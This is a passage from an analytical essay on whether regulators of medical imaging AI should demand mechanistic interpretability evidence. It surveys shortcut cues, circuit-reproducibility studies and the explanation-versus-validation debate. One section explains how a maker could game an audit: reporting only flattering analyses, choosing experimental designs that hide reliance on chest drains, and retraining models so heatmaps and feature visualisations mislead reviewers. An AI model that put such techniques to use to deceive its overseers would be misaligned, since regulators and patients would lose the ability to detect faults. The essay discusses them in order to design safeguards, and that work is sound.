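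None of these audits could measure how many cues it had missed, but a contest with planted faults can, because the organisers know what there is to find. In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues reported on a competition in which entrants designed tools to help paid members of the public identify faults in image networks. In one type of fault, a small patch added to any picture made the network give a particular wrong answer. The entries set a new record on the organisers' benchmark, but the organisers concluded that helping people diagnose such faults reliably was still difficult. Planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural shortcuts, and a regulator's specialists would have more time and training than the participants. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that a model has no shortcuts just because an audit found none.

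### How far medicine has got

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka wrote in their November 2025 survey that medicine "has seen no implementation" of mechanistic interpretability. That may be fair for hospitals and products, but it was already out of date for research. The SemanticLens audit had appeared that January, and *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) followed in July. In pathology, *EXPOSE* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to models that read tissue slides, aiming for results that hold up across data sources.

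Glyph is the largest of these medical projects. Holland and colleagues took existing models of abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of each, using data from 41,628 patients in total. The autoencoders produced 4,285 features, only 343 of them from the images. The researchers then tested whether each feature predicted any of 141 diagnoses that patients received one to four years after the scan. After a strict correction for the number of tests, 397 features were linked to at least one later diagnosis, with 4,463 links in all.

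The researchers froze the autoencoders and applied them to patients elsewhere. At a community hospital, 3,314 of the links (74.3%) reappeared. At the Mayo Clinic, 1,701 of 3,109 (54.7%) did, after the researchers left out the laboratory features because few patients had results. The features therefore capture more than the habits of one hospital.

Reproducibility doesn't make a feature legitimate, though. Some of Glyph's features mark tubes, drains and the effects of earlier surgery, and a link between drains and serious illness would probably appear in any hospital. Only 1,198 of the 4,463 links (26.8%) remained after the researchers adjusted for age, smoking and other features that might explain them. Fluid in the abdomen, for example, lost 54 of its 68 links, largely because it is a sign of general illness. Such adjustments could help an auditor judge which features merely stand in for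 something else.

Holland and colleagues designed Glyph to discover signs of disease, not to audit products, and they did not ablate features in a diagnostic system to see which outputs changed. But they did find an image feature that would trouble a regulator. It was linked to 96 of the 141 diagnoses, and 93 of those links held at the community hospital and 73 at the Mayo Clinic, yet nobody can say exactly what it depicts. It often appears in patients who have had their gallbladder removed, but that doesn't seem to explain its predictions. If a manufacturer's file contained such a feature, the reviewer would have to decide whether to refuse clearance because an influential and reliable feature can't be fully identified.

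### The verdict, case by case

The table gives a judgement on each main failure from the earlier sections. "Better testing" includes subgroup tests, tests at other hospitals and paired images. No regulator reviewed the research models, so the judgement for those is whether each method would have exposed the fault if a maker had tried to sell the model.

| Failure | Better testing | Heatmap | Internal audit | How sure |
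|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin classifier and surgical ink | Yes, with paired photographs | Probably, on photographs with ink | Probably, if the audit images included ink | High for testing, moderate for the rest |
| Same classifier and scale bars | Yes, with bars added to photographs | Possibly | Probably; a similar research model had a neuron for scales | High for testing, moderate for the audit, low for heatmaps |
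| Annalise triage software and chest drains (reliance unproven) | Yes for the false alarms, less clearly for their cause | Unlikely, since drains are thin | Possibly, including the cause | High for testing, low for the rest |
| Skin classifier's missed melanomas in Australia (cause unknown) | Probably, on similar patients | Unknown | Unknown | Moderate for testing |
| Mammography software's false alarms by race | Yes for the difference, not its cause | Unlikely | Possibly the cause | High for testing, low for the rest |
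| Research model and chest drains | Yes, once someone labelled the drains | Unlikely | Probably | High for testing, moderate for the rest |
| Research pneumonia model that recognised the hospital | Yes, without naming the cue | Partly; it could mark a metal marker but not scanner texture | Possibly | High for testing, low for the rest |
| Research COVID-19 detectors | Yes for the failure, only partly for its causes | Partly | Possibly | High for testing, moderate for heatmaps, low for the audit |
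| Frequent false alarms because a disease is rare | Yes, by simple arithmetic | No | No | High |
| Stroke software that doctors misunderstood | Only by testing how doctors use it | No | No | High |
| Uber's fatal crash in Tempe | Yes, with a test in which the object's label keeps changing | No | No | High |

Testing does best in all of these cases, and an internal audit would seldom have been the only way to discover that something was wrong. An audit would probably help most in explaining a difference that testing has already revealed. For instance, if the maker of the Annalise software could find the feature inside the model that represents drains, and removing it made the false alarms disappear, that would be strong evidence that drains caused them, though testing on more X-rays might also settle the question.

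These verdicts were made in hindsight, which makes some methods look more effective than they would have been. Many of the "yes" entries for testing assume that someone would have thought to test for the cue. That seems realistic for ink, since the doctors who photograph moles are often the people who mark them. It is less certain for drains, which a radiologist noticed only after reviewing a model's mistakes. But for the pneumonia model, comparing results between hospitals reveals the problem even if nobody has thought of metal markers.

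In principle, an internal audit needs less foresight, because the autoencoder lists features before anyone names them. In practice, Dreyer and colleagues started their medical audit with a list of known bad cues, and Fel and colleagues planted the drain shortcut themselves, so both teams knew what to look for. The evidence that auditors can find cues without such a list comes from images of horses and oxen, and from a skin-cancer audit that didn't examine internal features. The "probably" in the audit column should therefore be "possibly" for an auditor who didn't already know about the cue.

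The choice of cases also favours testing, because researchers discovered most of these failures by testing outputs. A fault that only an internal audit could find would be missing from the table. A fairer comparison would give two teams the same commercial product with an undisclosed fault and let only one team inspect the network's internals.

### Failures that lie outside the model

The last three rows of the table involve faults that even a perfect account of the network would not reveal. The false alarms result from the rarity of the disease, which a hospital can check against its own records. The maker of the stroke software could watch doctors use it before sale and change the label or the screen if they misread it. In Tempe, the fatal error was in ordinary code around the network, so a review would have had to cover that code, the braking rules and the safety driver's attention.

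Errors in the reference diagnoses are harder to notice. If the doctors who labelled the training images consistently overlooked small collapsed lungs, the network might learn to overlook them too. Its features could all concern the lungs, and an ablation could confirm that they drive the score, yet the product would still miss those patients. To discover the error, the maker would have to check the labels against better evidence, such as CT scans taken at about the same time.

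## Would two reviewers get the same explanation, and could a manufacturer shape it?

Two reviewers who chose their own methods could easily reach different explanations of the same model. In a test on a small language model, pairs of reasonable analyses led to different regulatory statements almost three-quarters of the time. Researchers get more consistent results on image models when they fix the method in advance. However, a manufacturer that knows the method could build a model to look good under it.

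### Why a regulator needs repeatable evidence

Before a hospital laboratory offers a new blood test, its staff measure the same sample many times, on different days and with different operators. If one laboratory reports a normal potassium level of 4.1 and another reports a dangerous 6.3 for the same blood, a doctor can't act on either number until somebody finds out which is wrong. Two badly calibrated machines can also agree on a false value, so laboratories also test samples whose true value they know.

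Interpretability evidence needs to be checked for agreement between analysts and for accuracy on networks whose workings are already known. If one analyst reports that chest drains account for most of a collapsed-lung detector's score and another reports that they hardly matter, a reviewer can't rely on either report. Networks suitable for the accuracy check are scarce because nobody has an independent record of what a commercial network learned.

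### One model, one task, 7,561 analyses

Mahale measured how much an explanation depends on the analyst's choices. The task was for GPT-2 small, an early language model, to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The goal of the analyses was to find a circuit, the set of connections responsible for this behaviour.

An analyst has to make seven choices along the way:

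- how to score each connection's importance
- what to put in place of a connection's signal when switching it off
- how to alter the sentences used for comparison
- how to measure whether the circuit works
- how strict to be when deciding the circuit's size
- how to word the prompts
- which random sample of prompts to use

Every option came from published software, so a competent analyst could defend any of them. Mahale preregistered the plan and set out to run 18,480 combinations. One scoring method crashed every time, which left 15,840. No circuit met the size rule in 8,279 of those. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, which a fixed program turned into a statement of the kind a manufacturer might file under the EU's AI Act, if the Act requires one. Each statement described where the circuit mainly lay (early, middle or late layers) and how widely it spread.

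The flip rate, F, is the chance that two different analyses lead to different statements. If N analyses produce k different statements, and n₁ of them give the first statement, n₂ the second and so on, then

F = 1 − [n₁(n₁ − 1) + n₂(n₂ − 1) + … + nₖ(nₖ − 1)] ÷ [N(N − 1)]

Mahale also proposes a criterion for filing. A maker may file the commonest statement only if

largest n ÷ N ≥ 1 − α

where α is the share of disagreement that the regulator will tolerate.

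Suppose ten analyses split six to four between "early layers" and "late layers". The flip rate is 1 − (6 × 5 + 4 × 3) ÷ (10 × 9), or 0.53. The most common statement, "early layers", has a 60% share. With a tolerance of 20%, it would need 80%, so the manufacturer could not file it.

In the real test, the flip rate was 73.2%. The most common of the nine statements, that the model uses a widely spread circuit in the early layers, came from 41.1% of the analyses. The second most common, that it uses a small circuit in the late layers, came from 28.5%. These two statements contradict each other about where the same model does the same task.

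The circuits themselves also differed. Mahale measured their overlap by dividing the number of connections two circuits share by the number that appear in either. The median overlap was 4%, which for two circuits of 200 connections each means about 15 shared connections.

The circuits were not equivalent. Mahale compared which examples each circuit got right, and pairs of circuits matched on 60% of examples, barely more than expected by chance given how often each was right.

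### How far the result reaches

The result comes from GPT-2 small, a language model rather than a vision model, and nobody knows whether it holds for larger models or other tasks. Mahale had registered a repeat on a second language model but had not run it when the paper appeared in August 2026.

Circuit size explains much of the disagreement. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate fell to 27.5%, against 42.3% for random circuits, so the analyses found something real. The gap held for circuits of up to 200 connections. Larger random circuits spread so evenly across the network that nearly all fit the same description, which makes them a poor comparison.

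About a third of the circuits had only ten connections, and the smallest circuits completed the task correctly only about half the time. A regulator could reasonably reject a circuit that doesn't reproduce the behaviour it is meant to explain. But rejecting those circuits wouldn't remove the problem, because circuits of 500 to 2,000 connections still had flip rates of 43% to 57% at equal size.

Standardising how analysts measure whether the circuit works helped more than standardising any other single choice, but still left a flip rate of 59.4%.

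The type of statement matters too. A reviewer of medical software needs to know whether the diagnosis depends on drains, and has little reason to care whether a computation happens in early or late layers. Two analysts might agree about the dependence on drains while disagreeing about the layers. Mahale did not test statements about what a diagnosis depends on.

### When several explanations fit equally well

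Some disagreement may be impossible to remove. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough that they could check every possible circuit. Its task was to output 1 only when its two inputs, each 0 or 1, differed.

Researchers found 85 circuits in one network that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each circuit could be validly read as a sequence of logical steps in 536 ways on average, which made more than 45,000 explanations in total. The researchers also tested two different algorithms as explanations by changing the network's internal values and comparing the results. Both passed, so the test didn't establish which was right.

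They then trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. This is weak evidence about medical imaging, but it shows that the problem can occur with images. Training a small network on several tasks at once reduced the number of valid explanations, so large networks trained on many tasks may also have fewer.

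Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied the effect of choosing different examples. They drew 100 random samples from the same collection of prompts and used each to search for a circuit. Across three language models, the average overlap between circuits was 56%, and the two larger models gave less stable circuits than GPT-2 small. The circuits differed partly because a connection's importance varies from one input to the next. The researchers caution that unstable results don't prove that several explanations are equally valid, since better methods or more data might reduce the variation.

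Even experts can take years to resolve such a conflict. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about how small networks learn a type of algebra. A third paper later showed that both were partly right, but that their results could not be compared directly because their experiments differed. A regulator with a deadline would have to decide before such a conflict was resolved.

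### Steadier results on image models

*Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) is the closest comparison for vision. The researchers looked for the circuits that image models use to recognise particular objects, and repeated the search 20 times per object with a different set of 128 photographs each time. The circuits typically overlapped by 60% to 80%, and using more photographs made them more consistent. The researchers think the remaining variation reflects real redundancy, with several overlapping circuits able to do the same job.

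They also tested whether their circuits affected the model's answers. Printing a misleading word in large letters on a photograph made one model name the wrong object 39.1% of the time. When they suppressed the circuit that responded to the text, that rate fell to 2.8%, while accuracy on clean photographs fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Suppressing other connections did not have this effect unless it also badly damaged the model's accuracy.

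Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, got even more consistent results by combining many searches. They randomly remove about 60% of the example images, search for a circuit using the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times, keeping only the components that appear in more than 95% of the searches. When they repeated the whole procedure 40 times on the same images, the circuits overlapped by 97% on average. The method also mathematically guarantees that the result will hold under small changes to the set of examples. In the main image experiments, the guarantee covered a change to one image.

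| Study | Models | What changed between analyses | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahale | One language model | Seven choices of method | 4% (median) |
| Méloux and colleagues, 2026 | Three language models | The sample of prompts | 56% (average) |
| Żukowska and colleagues | Image models | The sample of photographs | 60–80% |
| Anani and colleagues | Image models | Random choices within a fixed voting procedure | 97% (average) |

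The studies that found more agreement also changed less, so the table doesn't show that vision models are easier to explain. It does suggest that a regulator could get repeatable results by prescribing one method in detail.

However, a stable explanation can leave out the fault a regulator is looking for. The voting procedure tends to drop components that respond to things found in only some of the examples. For digital watches, it dropped neurons that responded to hands and wrists. Anani and colleagues count this as an advantage, since they want to know how the model represents a watch. But the procedure might also leave out a drain that appears in only some X-rays, even though the product still uses it. A circuit is also an inaccurate account of the product if it succeeds where the product fails. On one set of difficult photographs, the full network was right 7% of the time, while the voted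 circuits, each tested only on its own type of object, were right 94% of the time.

Sparse autoencoders have a similar weakness. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on one language model, changing only the random starting values. 30% of the features matched. Small autoencoders can be much more consistent. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), an average of 93% of features matched when the autoencoder had only 15.

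*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that recurring features carry most of the information the model uses and that each unstable feature has little effect, which is somewhat reassuring. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, notes that rare features vary the most. Every analysis would probably find a cue as common as a chest drain, though some might miss one that affects a small group of patients.

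### How a manufacturer could shape the explanation

A manufacturer could shape the explanation without falsifying anything. Suppose a quarter of the defensible methods make a collapsed-lung detector appear not to rely on chest drains. If the manufacturer tries ten of them and the results are independent, it has a 94% chance of getting at least one such result, which it could file without mentioning the others.

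A manufacturer could also shape the explanation through the design of the experiment. Żukowska and colleagues compared each photograph with a copy in which software had painted over the object but left the background alone. Anything the model took from the background was the same in both pictures, so it tended to drop out of the circuit. They chose this design to study how the model recognises objects. If a manufacturer painted over the collapsed lung and left the drain, the same design would hide the model's reliance on the drain.

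A manufacturer could also change the model itself. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) modified image classifiers to produce misleading feature visualisations, which are generated images meant to show what a part of a network responds to. The images showed something unrelated to what the network detected, yet one classifier's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, and another's didn't change. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) had earlier retrained classifiers so that heatmaps highlighted the wrong areas, also with hardly any change in accuracy. An ordinary performance test would not have revealed either manipulation.

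Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a start-up hiding a model's behaviour from a regulator's audit, but they say this may rarely be plausible. There is no evidence that a medical device maker has done it. Doing so would also be fraud in most circumstances, whereas reporting only the most flattering of several honest analyses might break no rule. Selective reporting is therefore the more likely problem.

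The same researchers found that, in ordinary networks, the artificial pictures activated different internal pathways from natural photographs of the same thing. Such pictures could mislead a reviewer even if the maker had prepared them in good faith.

### What a standard would have to include

Lan and colleagues report that the field has no widely enforced standard for checking its experiments. They want researchers to develop one in public, and they point to genetics, where scientists agreed on the minimum information that anyone reporting a certain type of experiment must provide. Their draft rules ask researchers to:

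- test an explanation on new and deliberately altered data
- report cases where it fails
- repeat the method on a randomised model, where it should find nothing
- confirm causes by intervention
- check that features recur when a sparse autoencoder is trained again

They also recommend trying each method on networks with known circuits. Researchers can build such networks and use them the way laboratories use known samples.

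Their invented medical example shows why repeating an analysis isn't enough. A language model reads short descriptions of patients and labels possible heart attacks as urgent. Researchers claim to have found the components responsible, and auditors who repeat the experiment get similar results. The auditors then notice that the researchers measured only the probability of the word "urgent". Suppose that activating a component raises this probability from 30% to 40%, but raises the probability of "not urgent" by the same amount, because unrelated words become less likely. The component seems important, but it hasn't changed the balance between the two answers. When the auditors measure that balance, they find that several components have little effect or the opposite effect, so they reject the claim.

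Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 80% across at least 100 random samples of the data. Mahale's criterion would require the manufacturer to list every defensible method, with citations, and report how many agree. The regulator then wouldn't have to decide which method is best. But a manufacturer could still leave out methods that disagree, so someone independent would have to check the list.

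A fixed protocol would deal with selective reporting more directly. The regulator could specify the method, the measure of success and the type of images before the maker ran anything, and require the maker to report every result. But the maker would then know exactly which test its model had to pass, and the manipulation that Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated depends on the examiner using a known, unchanging method.

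A regulator or an independent laboratory could therefore do part of the analysis itself, using images and methods the maker hasn't seen. It could also look for signs of tampering, for instance by checking whether artificial pictures and real X-rays activate the same parts of the network. This requires access to the trained model, which the EU's AI Act allows only as a last resort.

Regulators could avoid much of the disagreement by testing what an explanation predicts. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation doesn't have to be the only correct one if its purpose is to predict or control what the model does. The manufacturer of a skin classifier might state that removing the classifier's feature for surgical ink will prevent at least 90% of the false alarms that ink causes. An independent laboratory could test this on new photographs. Two analysts who described the feature differently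 could both pass. A manufacturer that had disguised the feature would probably fail, because the laboratory would measure diagnoses on real photographs rather than inspect pictures of the network's internal parts.

Such a test can confirm that ink matters, but not that the model has no other shortcuts.

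## If a system works, does it matter that nobody knows how?

If explanations vary this much between analysts, a regulator could ignore them and judge products by their results. Medicine often does this with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades without agreeing on why it helps. These drugs are a good reason not to require an explanation in every case. They are a weaker defence of current practice, because most imaging software hasn't been through anything like a drug trial.

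### The argument from drugs

The argument has three premises:

- Medical theories about why treatments work are often incomplete or wrong.
- A good trial can show that a treatment works, whatever the truth of the theory behind it.
- If regulators reject a more accurate system because nobody can explain it, some patients will miss a correct diagnosis.

It concludes that regulators should demand proof of accuracy for each specific use and should not demand an explanation.

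History supports the first premise. Surgeons treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy for decades because they believed that removing more tissue made the cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that the theory was false. Researchers also hoped that large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A would prevent lung cancer. They stopped a trial in high-risk people early because those taking the supplements were more likely to get cancer and to die. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although their developers usually have a theory of how they should work.

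Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues applied the argument to AI in a 2021 *Lancet* article, quoted in Error Statistics' *The AI/ML Wars* (2022). Scientists still disagree about how acetaminophen (paracetamol) relieves pain, but many randomised trials have shown that it is safe and effective. Ghassemi and colleagues want developers to test AI just as rigorously, "across as many diverse and distinct populations as possible".

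These cases show the danger of trusting an untested theory, but knowing the mechanism could still be useful alongside a trial. The proposals considered here would add an explanation to the test results. Whether the third premise holds depends on how strict the rule is. Making a company investigate its network doesn't reduce the network's accuracy, but refusing to clear any network the company can't explain could keep a better product off the market.

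### Trusting a process because it is reliable

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give a more general defence, which they call computational reliabilism. Its first premise is that people are justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that is right most of the time. Its second is that they can establish this without seeing inside the process. They can compare its outputs with known answers, check whether the results survive changes to the model, look at its track record and consult experts. It follows that a doctor can be justified in believing an output that nobody can explain. The central claim, in symbols, is

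P(next results right | reliable process) > P(next results right | unreliable process that has been lucky so far)

Suppose two detectors have each classified 20 X-rays correctly. One is right 95% of the time, while the other guesses and had about a one-in-a-million chance of getting all 20 right. On the next X-ray, the first has a 95% chance of being right and the second only 50%. A long, successful test is evidence that a doctor is using the first kind, even if nobody knows how either one works.

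But whether a system is right "most of the time" depends on which cases are counted. In the invented example used earlier, a detector found 98% of collapsed lungs in patients with a chest drain and 50% in patients without one. It was right most of the time overall, but a doctor with an untreated patient needs the 50% figure. Philosophers call this the generality problem, because the same process can be reliable or unreliable depending on how broadly one describes it.

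Durán and Jongsma also argue that transparency only moves the problem, because if an opaque tool explains an opaque algorithm, trust in the tool still has to be justified. The objection applies to sparse autoencoders, which are themselves trained networks, but experiments can address it. If removing a skin classifier's supposed "ink" feature prevents false alarms on new photographs, the explanation has led to a correct prediction, and an examiner can trust it for the same kind of reason that Durán and Jongsma give for trusting the classifier.

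They allow for such evidence themselves. They suggest transparency as an additional sign of reliability, and at one point they call it "necessary, although not sufficient". This is in tension with their main claim that reliability doesn't require transparency, as Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) note in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*.

### Explanations that give false comfort

Babic, Gerke and colleagues argued in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) that requiring explanations could do harm. They were writing about tools that fit a second, simpler model to the outputs of an opaque one. They argued that the simpler model may not give the real reasons for an output, and that users will think they understand more than they do. They also argued that a strict rule would exclude complex models that may be the most accurate at reading images. They concluded that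 regulators should not make explainability a fixed condition of marketing and should instead demand more clinical trials, at least for higher-risk devices.

They call the false sense of insight "ersatz understanding". Ghassemi has a similar worry. The University of Toronto's *Making AI more 'explainable' in health-care settings may lead to more mistakes* reports that, in one experiment, people were less likely to catch obvious errors when they could see a model's formula than when they couldn't. In Ghassemi's research, experts rated advice as less reliable when they thought it came from AI, but the advice influenced their decisions as much as it influenced novices' decisions.

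This is good evidence against assuming that an explanation will make a doctor more careful. It is weaker evidence against internal audits, which both teams partly allow for. Babic and colleagues accept that imperfect explanations can help researchers form hypotheses to test, though they distinguish this from requiring explanations before a system can be marketed. Ghassemi's team supports using explanations to audit systems for flaws and bias.

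Part of the first premise doesn't apply to mechanistic explanations, because they come from altering the model itself, but they can still give false comfort. In the SemanticLens audit, for example, switching off 40 suspect neurons barely reduced the melanoma classifier's sensitivity to misleading cues.

More recent papers have not resolved the dispute. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, concludes that many explanation methods are unstable, only loosely reflect the model's logic and may add uncertainty. In *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026) warn that an explanation can be persuasive without giving much evidence that a prediction is reliable. They would judge an explanation by what it enables a clinician, patient or hospital to do.

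By contrast, *Explainable AI in Healthcare* calls explainability "a clinical and ethical imperative" even if explanations are sometimes unstable or misleading, and relies on clinicians to limit the harm. This safeguard is weak because clinicians in the large randomised study followed a biased model even when heatmaps showed what was wrong.

### What a mechanism adds to a trial

A trial supports a conclusion about the kinds of people and places it included. Knowing how the system works helps in judging whether the result applies to others that differ.

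In the invented example, 80% of the patients with a collapsed lung had a drain, and the detector's overall sensitivity was 88.4%. Suppose an emergency department sees patients before treatment, so only 10% have a drain. If the detector performs as before in each group, its sensitivity there will be

0.10 × 98% + 0.90 × 50% = 54.8%

The original result was correct but would badly mislead this department. Subgroup results are enough for this calculation only if someone knows that drains matter.

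Both sides can cite a well-known model that predicted pneumonia deaths from patient records instead of images. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported that an accurate neural network predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma than for other patients. Hospitals usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment saved lives. The prediction was correct under that policy, but a hospital that used it to decide who needed intensive care could have sent home patients with asthma who were at high risk.

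Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. Defenders of opaque models reply that the mistake would be using a prediction for a decision that nobody had tested it on. They are right, but someone has to notice that the two uses differ, and in this case the sign was the odd role of asthma in the model.

### The Russo-Williamson thesis

Philosophers of medicine have debated a general form of this idea since 2007, when Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed what became the Russo-Williamson thesis. It holds that to establish that A causes B in medicine, researchers normally need to show that A and B are correlated and that a mechanism links them. The correlation has to hold among people who are alike in any potential confounders, C:

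P(B | A, C) ≠ P(B | C)

This means that once C is known, learning A still changes the probability of B. The thesis also requires a mechanism because a correlation can have another cause even after researchers have made every adjustment they can think of.

In a deliberately absurd trial in 2000, a researcher arranged a prayer for a randomly chosen group of patients who had been in hospital with bloodstream infections between 1990 and 1996. According to the records, this group had spent less time in hospital than the others. Hardly anyone would conclude that the prayer had worked backwards in time, because no known mechanism could produce that effect.

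The thesis requires only evidence that a mechanism exists, not a detailed account of it. Several large, careful trials can provide that evidence by ruling out other explanations for a correlation, so aspirin is not a clear counterexample. Illari (2011), in *Mechanistic evidence*, finds the original wording ambiguous and defends only the weaker versions of the thesis.

For the collapsed-lung detector, A could be the collapse, B a high score and C the presence of a drain. Subgroup testing examines patients with and without drains separately to check whether the score still depends on the collapse. But C includes only the confounders that somebody has identified, and evidence from inside the model might reveal others. The thesis was written about causes of illness and recovery, so it supports a requirement for mechanistic explanations only by analogy. Even then, its modest form wouldn't require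 a complete account of the network.

Mechanisms matter most when researchers can't run a direct test. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) had evidence that d-limonene caused cancer in male rats, but did not extend the finding to humans because the damage depended on a protein specific to male rats. For benzo[a]pyrene, IARC had no human studies that measured both exposure and cancer. It still concluded that the chemical causes cancer in humans, because strong evidence showed that the mechanism found in animals also operated in people. Animal tests were positive for both chemicals, and IARC used the evidence about mechanisms to decide whether the results applied to humans.

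Evidence of a mechanism varies in quality. The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine puts reasoning from mechanisms at the bottom of its scale, partly because so many plausible explanations have failed. *Evaluating Evidence of Mechanisms* (Parkkinen, Wallmann and colleagues, 2018) instead proposes grading each piece of evidence by the method used, how well the researchers carried it out, and the stability of the results.

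A reviewer checking a maker's claim about an ink feature could ask whether the maker removed that feature (ablation), removed other features for comparison, and got the same result when it repeated the analysis.

### Is a vision system like a drug?

Véliz and colleagues contrast aspirin, which is the same molecule every year, with neural networks, whose parameters can change with a software update. The contrast is weaker for products that stay fixed between updates, but fixed software can still go out of date. In their example, an algorithm learns that cancers are often severe in patients who live near a toxic factory. If the factory later closes, the algorithm may overestimate the severity of cancers there, and some patients may have unnecessary surgery. Drugs can lose their effect too, as antibiotics do when bacteria become resistant, but doctors know why this happens and can test for it.

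The larger difference is in how drugs and imaging software are tested. A randomised drug trial assigns treatment by chance, so a large difference in outcomes probably comes from the drug. A test on stored images measures how often software agrees with experts, not whether patients benefit. Babic and colleagues note that most AI devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, usually without a clinical trial. Randomised studies of imaging software exist, including one that measured whether stroke software shortened the wait for treatment, but makers of cleared products seldom test beyond stored images. Anyone who defends these products by pointing to acetaminophen should therefore want regulators to demand much more testing.

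Drug trial results also apply more reliably across hospitals. People vary in age, genes and other illnesses, but patients in Boston and Madrid have much the same biology. A vision system's performance depends on scanners, settings and local habits, which a hospital can change by buying new equipment. Confidence that a drug tested in Boston will work in Madrid already rests on mechanistic knowledge of how human bodies absorb, process and respond to drugs. Even when nobody knows why a drug works, its developers usually know how the body breaks it down and how long it lasts. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how a newly trained network will handle images from an unfamiliar scanner.

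Failures can be hard to see in both drugs and software. If a drug slightly raises the rate of heart attacks, each one looks like an ordinary heart attack. If a detector misses a collapsed lung because the X-ray shows no drain, the miss looks like an ordinary error. But a suspected fault is easier to test for in software, because an engineer can run it on the same X-ray with and without a drain, while a doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient at once.

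Véliz and colleagues observe that how aspirin works is a fact of nature, while how an algorithm works depends on the people who build it. Those people can also inspect every parameter of the network and remove any part thousands of times without hurting anyone. Pharmacologists have never had that kind of access to a patient, so a software company's ignorance is harder to excuse. Even with this access, however, current methods often give only a partial explanation.

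### What a drug label has to disclose

To win approval for a drug in the US, a company needs well-controlled studies showing that the drug works, but it doesn't have to prove how. Under section 201.57 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the label of a newer prescription drug must summarise what is known about its established mechanism of action in humans. If the mechanism is unknown, the label must state that the information is lacking.

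A company can satisfy a disclosure rule by admitting that it doesn't know how its drug works. Doctors then know that the case for the drug rests on trials and experience, but they have no more evidence that it is safe or effective. Under a rule that required proof of the mechanism, the company would have to run experiments, and it could lose approval if they failed or were inconclusive.

The drug precedent therefore supports a disclosure rule for vision systems better than it supports requiring either no explanation or a proven one. The maker of a collapsed-lung detector could state whether it knows which features drive the score and what experiments support that claim. The word "established" would matter here too, because a maker shouldn't be able to present a few attractive heatmaps as knowledge of how its product works.

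### Are patients and doctors owed reasons?

Some writers think people are entitled to reasons whether or not explanations make products safer. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, contrasts the "Validation View", that good testing is enough to justify using an output, with the "Explanation View", that the clinician must also be able to understand why the system produced it. Holm defends the Explanation View for decisions that doctors and patients make together.

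Holm's example comes from *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, by Bjerring and Busch. An opaque system ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. Her doctor can tell her that the system is accurate and describe the side effects, but can't explain why it ranked this operation above the alternatives, so the patient has little to question. Véliz and colleagues add that such a ranking may contain hidden judgements, such as how much pain a longer life is worth.

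Durán and Jongsma reply that the threat to the patient's autonomy comes from a lack of choice. If the system lists several suitable treatments with their risks, she and her doctor can choose according to her values, even if the ranking is opaque. This helps, but she still wouldn't know why the system ranked one option first.

The case for requiring reasons is weaker when software only reports a finding, such as a collapsed lung, because a radiologist can check the X-ray and the patient can ask for a second opinion or another scan. Holm accepts that good testing may be enough for some medical decisions. Clinicians may still want an explanation. *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study with heart specialists, starts from the view that clinicians must be able to understand and verify the logic behind a model's predictions.

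A reviewer's file wouldn't meet these claims, because the patient wants to know about one scan and the file would describe how features behave across thousands of images. Much of it would probably also be confidential. The file could help indirectly if experiments showed that a detector relied on drains, since the regulator could then require a warning telling doctors not to take a negative result as reassurance in an untreated patient. But if patients are owed reasons, that is a better argument for a readable model, or for a right to human review, than for a mechanistic explanation held by the regulator.

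### Which disagreements could research settle?

Many of the disputed claims can be tested. Researchers can measure whether explanations make doctors overconfident, how much less accurate readable models are, and how often good results at one hospital hold at another. They could also test whether examining a model's internals reveals faults that thorough performance testing misses. That question matters most in deciding whether to require mechanistic explanations, and it has the least direct evidence.

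Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same figures. Suppose an opaque system finds 95 of every 100 cancers and a readable one finds 92. A study can establish those numbers, but it can't determine whether giving patients reasons is worth missing three more cancers in every 100. Babic and colleagues think the answer depends on the decision. They put accuracy first for software that detects irregular heart rhythms. For software that allocates scarce dialysis machines, they would accept some loss of accuracy so that people could see that the rules were fair.

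Regulators face a similar choice when they can't tell whether a useful product relies on a shortcut. If they wait for an explanation, patients who could have benefited now will go without the product. If they clear it, a fault that an investigation would have found may harm some later patients. Better evidence would show how large each group is likely to be, but regulators would still have to decide how much risk to accept for one group to help the other.

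## What would a requirement cost, and what could be asked for instead?

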